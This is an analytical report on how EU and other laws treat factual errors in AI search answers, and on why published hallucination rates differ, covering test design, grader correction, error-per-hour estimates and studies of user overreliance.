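Microsoft writes in its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 that it tracks how often the filters it applies to searches and prompts block too much or too little, and that people oversee the results. The report does not give these error rates, which would describe only the filters, not the answers.

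The report's content moderation figures don't include false answers from Bing's AI features. Microsoft explains in a footnote that the DSA's definition of content moderation generally doesn't fit these features, because users don't provide the output. That's a reasonable reading of a law written mostly with social media in mind.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Until then, the company can add features to ChatGPT without assessing their systemic risks under the DSA.

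Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. That is close to the 172 million that Microsoft reports for Bing. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it isn't clear how far the duty extends to those conversations. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election, where the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates but may not apply if they then discuss whom to vote for.

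Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way around this, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems" and they think the chat function may be one. They add that how OpenAI trains its models also affects the reliability of the search answers, so a proper assessment would have to look at the model as a whole.

The distinction would be awkward to apply in a test, because ChatGPT might search the web for a registration deadline one day and answer the same question from its training data the next. Answers from training data are more likely to be outdated, so an assessment limited to web searches could leave out some of the worst answers.

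### Liability for a false answer

A company can also face consequences after a false answer appears. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026). The ruling doesn't bind courts in other EU countries, but it makes false overviews a legal risk for Google.

Risk assessors look at how often a feature goes wrong and how badly, but a person can sue over a single false answer, even if the average error rate is low. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to care about rare errors that a random sample would miss. It works best for people or businesses with an obvious injury and enough money for a lawyer. A voter who missed a deadline because of an AI answer might never find out why, let alone sue.

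Platforms normally have some legal protection, known as safe harbour, for material their users upload. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, and might have given OpenAI a claim to that protection. Microsoft's footnote about Bing supports the opposite view, because if users don't provide the text of an AI answer, it is harder to argue that anyone but the company is responsible for it, even though the facts may come from someone else's website.

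### The AI Act, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds few duties that cover ordinary factual errors. Its accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general web search isn't one of them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, but a wrong date in a search answer is unlikely to count as one. Under the Act's recitals, a company that builds such a model into a designated search engine and meets its DSA risk duties is presumed to have met the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant new risks emerge.

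Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar requirement. A search company must assess the risks again before it makes any significant change to its service, but the assessment covers only illegal content and content harmful to children. It might cover some of the eating-disorder answers that Common Sense Media found, but it usually wouldn't cover a wrong polling date.

The United States has no comparable federal law. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and a company can release an AI search feature there without showing a regulator any test results.

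### Whether the duty changes releases

AI Overviews reached the first EU countries in March 2025, ten months after the US launch. Google writes that it based some of the safeguards on lessons from the earlier launch, and that this made the feature safer for new EU users. Europeans did avoid the first weeks of the US release, when the feature advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The DSA may have contributed to the delay, but Google also had to prepare the feature in several languages and deal with EU competition law. In its account of the launch, Google doesn't attribute any particular change to the risk assessment.

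Most outside reviewers doubt that the published assessments achieve much. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law found five major gaps in the first three rounds. It concludes in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the assessments are unlikely to provide "meaningful transparency or accountability" in their current form. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* made a similar criticism of the first round.

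Two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, examined how the second set of reports dealt with elections and civic discourse. Their paper, *From first to second iteration*, found no substantive progress and criticised companies for still blaming risks in these areas mainly on "bad actors". That approach makes some sense for scams and propaganda but works badly for accidental errors, such as Copilot naming a dead pope as the current one.

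The first EU report on systemic risks covers generative AI but draws partly on the companies' own assessments and audits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. It can't supply test results that companies left out of those documents. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique that focuses on social media, found the report inadequate on both the risks and the remedies.

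The digital rights group EFF has the opposite worry, that categories such as "civic discourse" are so vague that they make it easy for politicians to use the DSA for their own ends. The objection is serious because officials who can define misinformation loosely might press a search engine to suppress answers they dislike. Measuring error rates would help with both problems. If companies had to publish the share of answers about voting that give a wrong date or rule, along with the questions and grading instructions, the public would learn more and officials would have less to interpret.

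The DSA may also let outsiders measure the risk. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks and whether its safeguards are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also request a random sample of health or election searches that produced an overview, with personal details removed, and have doctors or election officials grade the answers. Google could no longer object that the searches were unrealistic, since real users would have made them, but it would probably raise objections about privacy and trade secrets.

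## Why published error rates differ

OpenAI reported that 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong. Journalists reported that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 got 94 percent of their questions wrong. GPT-5.2 is the newer and better model, but it surely isn't a hundred times more accurate. Most of the gap comes from what the testers asked, what they counted and how they graded it.

### The questions

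The Grok 3 figure comes from a February 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Staff picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. Overall, more than 60 percent of the answers were wrong, and the error rate ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

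Few people search this way, and parts of the task were easy to get wrong. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), so the right response was sometimes to admit failure. ChatGPT never declined to answer. It misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. The graders also required a working link, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Its 94 percent error rate therefore probably includes many answers that named the right article but made up the address.

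Published error rates depend partly on how the test questions were selected. The Tow Center used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. This was a fair way to show that AI tools fail at something ordinary search does easily, but it guaranteed that ordinary search would succeed. For SimpleQA, OpenAI removed any question that all four of its models answered correctly, which raised those models' error rates on the test.

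Even the share of questions whose correct answer is yes can change an error rate. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and simulated a hurried user who accepts the first definite answer in the search results. This user was right more than 88 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 32 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the search engine, when it was no.

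The correct answer was yes for about 69 percent of the questions. If a search engine gets 90 percent of those right and 40 percent of the others, its overall accuracy is about 74 percent. If the answer were yes for only half of the questions, the same search engine would score 65 percent.

### Questions without an answer

Liu and colleagues also tested AI models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Max. It gave a definite answer to only 42.7 percent of the questions, and 78.9 percent of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, that makes about 337 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 573 without a definite answer. An assessor could report any of these rates:

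| What the assessor computes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of definite answers | 90 ÷ 427 | 21% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 90 ÷ 1,000 | 9% |
| Wrong or missing answers, out of all questions | 663 ÷ 1,000 | 66% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 90 ÷ 663 | 14% |

The last row shows how Artificial Analysis computes its hallucination rate. Qwen-Max was the most accurate of the nine systems in the study when it gave a definite answer, but the least accurate if missing answers count as errors. The 9 percent figure is probably the most useful of the four for assessing misinformation risk, because it is the share of questions that would leave someone with a false answer. But a company that looked only at that figure might release a product that hardly ever answers.

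### Claims and whole answers

Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each claim has the same chance of being unsupported, and one bad claim doesn't make another more likely, then:

share of answers with an unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − claim-level rate)^(claims per answer)

Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in 7,491 AI Overviews, or about 13 per overview, and found 11 percent of them unsupported. If errors were independent and every overview had 13 claims, 78 percent of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89^13), but the actual share was 58 percent.

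The formula overestimates how many overviews contain unsupported claims because those claims cluster. If Google's model misreads one page about the Northvale train, it may get the price, the timetable and the bike rule wrong in the same overview, then make no errors in the next. The 4,350 overviews with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 each. If the claims had failed independently, the unsupported ones would have been spread over more overviews, at about 1.9 each. Length matters too, because overviews contained anywhere from 0 to 64 claims, and one with only two or three has a good chance of containing no unsupported ones.

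Clustering can be much stronger than this. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites an audit in which about 30 percent of a leading system's claims were unsupported, but only about half of its responses contained at least one such claim. Without clustering, those figures would imply that a typical response contained about two claims, and most surely contain more.

The choice of unit can also make two studies seem to disagree more than they do. Oumi found that about one in three claims was unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. But 56 percent of the correct overviews in Oumi's test contained something that the linked sources didn't support, close to the 58 percent in Xu and colleagues' study. An assessor should publish both the per-claim and per-overview rates, because neither can replace the other.

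### Sample size

Most published error rates come from samples, so some of the difference between them is luck. For a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ sample size)

If Oumi graded all 4,326 searches, the margin of error on its 91 percent accuracy rate is 0.85 percentage points. Oumi dropped some overviews, but even if it graded only half of them, the margin would be 1.2 points. Chance therefore explains very little of the gap between Oumi's result and anyone else's.

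However, the formula covers only the random error from sampling one set of questions. With a million questions like SimpleQA's, the margin would shrink to about a twentieth of a percentage point, but the test still wouldn't measure how often AI Overviews get train times wrong. The choice of questions can change a result by tens of points, as the EBU's news test showed, so an assessor's extra money is usually better spent on making the questions more realistic than on adding more.

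Very rare failures are an exception, because they do require enormous samples. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p. This rule of three gives the limit of 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent, for the 200-question Copilot test described earlier.

By the same rule, Google would have to fully check about 21 million randomly chosen answers and find no violations to confirm the rate in its *AI Overviews*, fewer than one policy violation per 7 million queries. A person who checked one answer a minute would need 350,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. If Google found one violation, the required sample would grow to about 33 million. Google could have used software for much of the checking, but then the result would depend on how many violations the software missed.

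### Correcting for the grader

A grader can miss real errors and can also mark correct answers as wrong. The share of wrong answers that it catches is its sensitivity, and the share of right answers that it passes is its specificity. (Some papers define these the other way round, because they measure accuracy instead of errors.) The error rate that the grader reports is a mixture of the errors it catches and its false alarms:

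reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

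Suppose a grader marks 9 percent of answers as wrong, and that it catches 95 percent of wrong answers (a sensitivity of 0.95) and passes 97 percent of right ones (a specificity of 0.97). The true error rate is then (0.09 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03), or about 6.5 percent. In a set of 1,000 answers, 65 would be wrong. The grader would flag about 62 of those, along with about 28 of the 935 right answers, for a total of 90. Nearly a third of the reported errors would be false alarms, even though the grader judges about 97 percent of answers correctly.

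These values are only assumptions, and other reasonable ones give quite different results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the grader reports 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 8.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 10.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0% |

False alarms alone account for all the reported errors in the last row. Oumi's accuracy figure is probably closest to the second row, because Oumi's grader had the correct answers to compare with. The correction could matter more for Oumi's figures on whether the linked pages support each claim.

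Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader makes bad systems look better and good systems look worse. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, the reported error rate is too high when the true rate is below 37.5 percent and too low when it is above. Most released products should have true rates well below 37.5 percent, where false alarms distort the reported rate more than missed errors do. But a very low reported rate, like the 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2, can include very few false alarms, so the doubt is about how many errors the grader missed.

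To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade some of the same answers, and these estimates add uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose they check 500 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and their results match the sensitivity and specificity in the first row. The corrected rate of 6.5 percent then has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, twice that of the uncorrected 9 percent. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to check more right answers than wrong ones.

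Correction cannot make a very poor grader's results reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 0.6, for example, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

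Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that skips sensitivity and specificity. The AI grader marks a large set of answers, people mark a small random sample of the same kind, and the assessor uses the sample to see how far the grader is off:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large set + (people's rate − grader's rate on the small sample)

The grader might flag 9 percent of 10,000 answers. If it flags 9.6 percent of a sample of 500, and people find 7 percent of that sample wrong, its rate for the sample is 2.6 points too high. The corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is then 9 − 2.6, or 6.4 percent. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight if it often disagrees with people. If the grader is useless, it gets no weight, and the estimate is the people's 7 percent.

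This method often gives a smaller margin of error than Rogan and Gladen's. But Lee and colleagues show that it can go wrong if the sample that people check differs from the large set, for instance by containing a larger share of hard questions. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works in that case, provided the grader is equally good at spotting errors in both sets. The grader may not be if the large set comes from a new model with a more persuasive style.

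Both methods also assume that the human graders are right. OpenAI concluded that its automated grader for GPT-5 was finding real errors that people had missed. If so, either formula would have adjusted the grader's results towards less accurate human judgments.

### Errors per hour

After Oumi's test, several news outlets estimated how many wrong answers Google gives. The calculation is:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share with an AI answer × error rate

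Google (2025) reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, based on internal data from January 2025. The figure is approximate, and a Google executive was still using it more than a year later even though he said volume was growing, according to Daily Tribune's *Google powers up in scam war* (2026). Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* mentions an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion.

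TechSpot wrote that users could see more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which is 10 percent of 571 million searches. TechSpot therefore rounded up Oumi's 9 percent error rate and assumed that every search produces an AI Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of all searches produce one and calculated 225 billion errors a year.

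Measured shares are much lower. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an overview. Xu and colleagues got 13.7 percent for trending searches a year later. With Google's volume and Oumi's 9 percent, the choice of share makes a sevenfold difference:

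| Share of searches with an overview | Basis | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption | 51 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 18% | Chapekis and colleagues | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues | 7 million |

None of these shares is known to hold for all Google searches. The Pew sample consists of real searches, but only by Americans and from before Google expanded the feature further. Pew's researchers checked for overviews by reloading the results pages in April, and some pages may have changed by then. The trending searches are newer but disproportionately about sports. Many also repeat from day to day, and counting each distinct query once raises the share to 16 percent.

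The 9 percent is even less certain, because multiplying it by all of Google's traffic assumes that overviews are wrong as often on everyday questions, such as how long to boil an egg, as on SimpleQA's trivia. Still, even a low error rate would produce many errors. If 13.7 percent of searches get an overview and only one overview in 10,000 is wrong, Google would show nearly 8,000 wrong answers an hour. But the estimate of "millions of errors an hour" is no more reliable than the numbers used to calculate it, and it doesn't measure how many of the errors anyone read or believed.

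### Whether people notice

An error does less harm if the reader spots it. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this at Microsoft Research. Ninety people were asked to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business by comparing each car's cargo space with its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The last of the five comparisons included a Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool often gave that car's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the seats folded down.

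On the first four comparisons, the group using the AI tool was about as accurate as the group using ordinary search and took half as long. On the last one, 93 percent of the ordinary search group chose correctly, compared with only 47 percent of the AI group. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 30 asked a single question, and all 30 accepted the tool's answer, which was wrong for 23 of them and right for 7. Nobody who saw the oddly small cargo space figure looked it up again. Afterwards, the AI group rated their tool as no less reliable than the other group rated theirs.

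In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool marked figures in red when the model gave them a low probability. Accuracy on the hard question was 26 percent without marking, 53 percent with red marking, and 58 percent when the tool also marked high-probability figures in green. This result is promising, but the researchers had chosen a question for which the model's answer was wrong and had a low probability. The marking wouldn't help with errors to which a model gives a high probability.

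These models are now very old and answered without looking anything up, so their accuracy figures don't apply to current products. People's behaviour seems to have changed less. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ten ordinary links. Another saw the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, and the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer.

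| | Links only | Links and a wrong overview |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 |

People who saw the wrong overview did much worse than the group with only links, but were about as confident. A third group also got a chatbot that coached them in checking sources without giving the answer. They scored 52.2 percent, which wasn't clearly different from the score of the group with only links. Many spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot and then opened fewer pages, and some were annoyed that it wouldn't tell them the answer.

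People catch more errors when they know the source material. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help, and researchers then secretly replaced the assistant with one that gave false answers. Accuracy fell to around 20 percent among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. Among those who had, it was only 5 to 9 percent lower than without AI. Someone reading an AI summary of a meeting they missed is in the same position as the people who hadn't watched.

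In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council, many respondents said they checked AI output, for example by comparing answers with other websites. But in Pew's browsing data, people clicked on a cited source in only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview.

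The survey and the browsing data can both be right. Someone may check answers about medicine but not about a film's release date, and may check with a new search, which wouldn't count as a click on a source. Chapekis and colleagues note that their data can't prove that overviews cause people to click less, but a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent. A company that relies on links and warnings to limit the harm should assume that most readers won't open the links.

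### What to compare the rate with

People also make mistakes when they use ordinary search. In Bink and colleagues' study, a third of those who saw only links got the medical question wrong. Search results are often skewed towards "yes" answers. Snippets that gave only a "yes" were twice as common as those that gave only a "no", and when people's first click went to one of these two kinds, it went to a "yes" 97 percent of the time. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding in China that ordinary search did badly on questions whose answer was "no".

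Liu and colleagues also found that search engines, AI models and AI overviews were similarly accurate, at 73 to 79 percent, when they gave a definite answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar result from controlled experiments, in which people with AI were on average about as accurate as people with web search. However, people with AI may do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, so the average can be misleading.

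A rough calculation can compare these two effects. In the Microsoft experiment, an error-prone tool lowered people's accuracy by 46 points. In the medical one, a wrong overview lowered it by 23. If 9 percent of AI answers are wrong and cause losses of this size, AI search would lead to about two to four extra mistakes per 100 questions. To offset them, the other 91 percent of answers would have to raise people's accuracy by about 2 to 5 points. That seems possible, but neither experiment showed such a gain. In the Microsoft study, accuracy on the routine questions did not differ significantly, and the medical study didn't test a correct overview. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although some do more harm than others.

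The comparison also depends on how people use ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that the sites that overviews cite were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but most people don't read the whole page. The top result, which people are most likely to click, was slightly more credible than the overview's sources (0.78 versus 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1), and so were the top three results.

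For office software, the baseline is a colleague's notes or the worker's own reading. Copilot helped British civil servants with summaries but hurt their work in Excel, which even a precise error rate for Copilot alone couldn't have shown.
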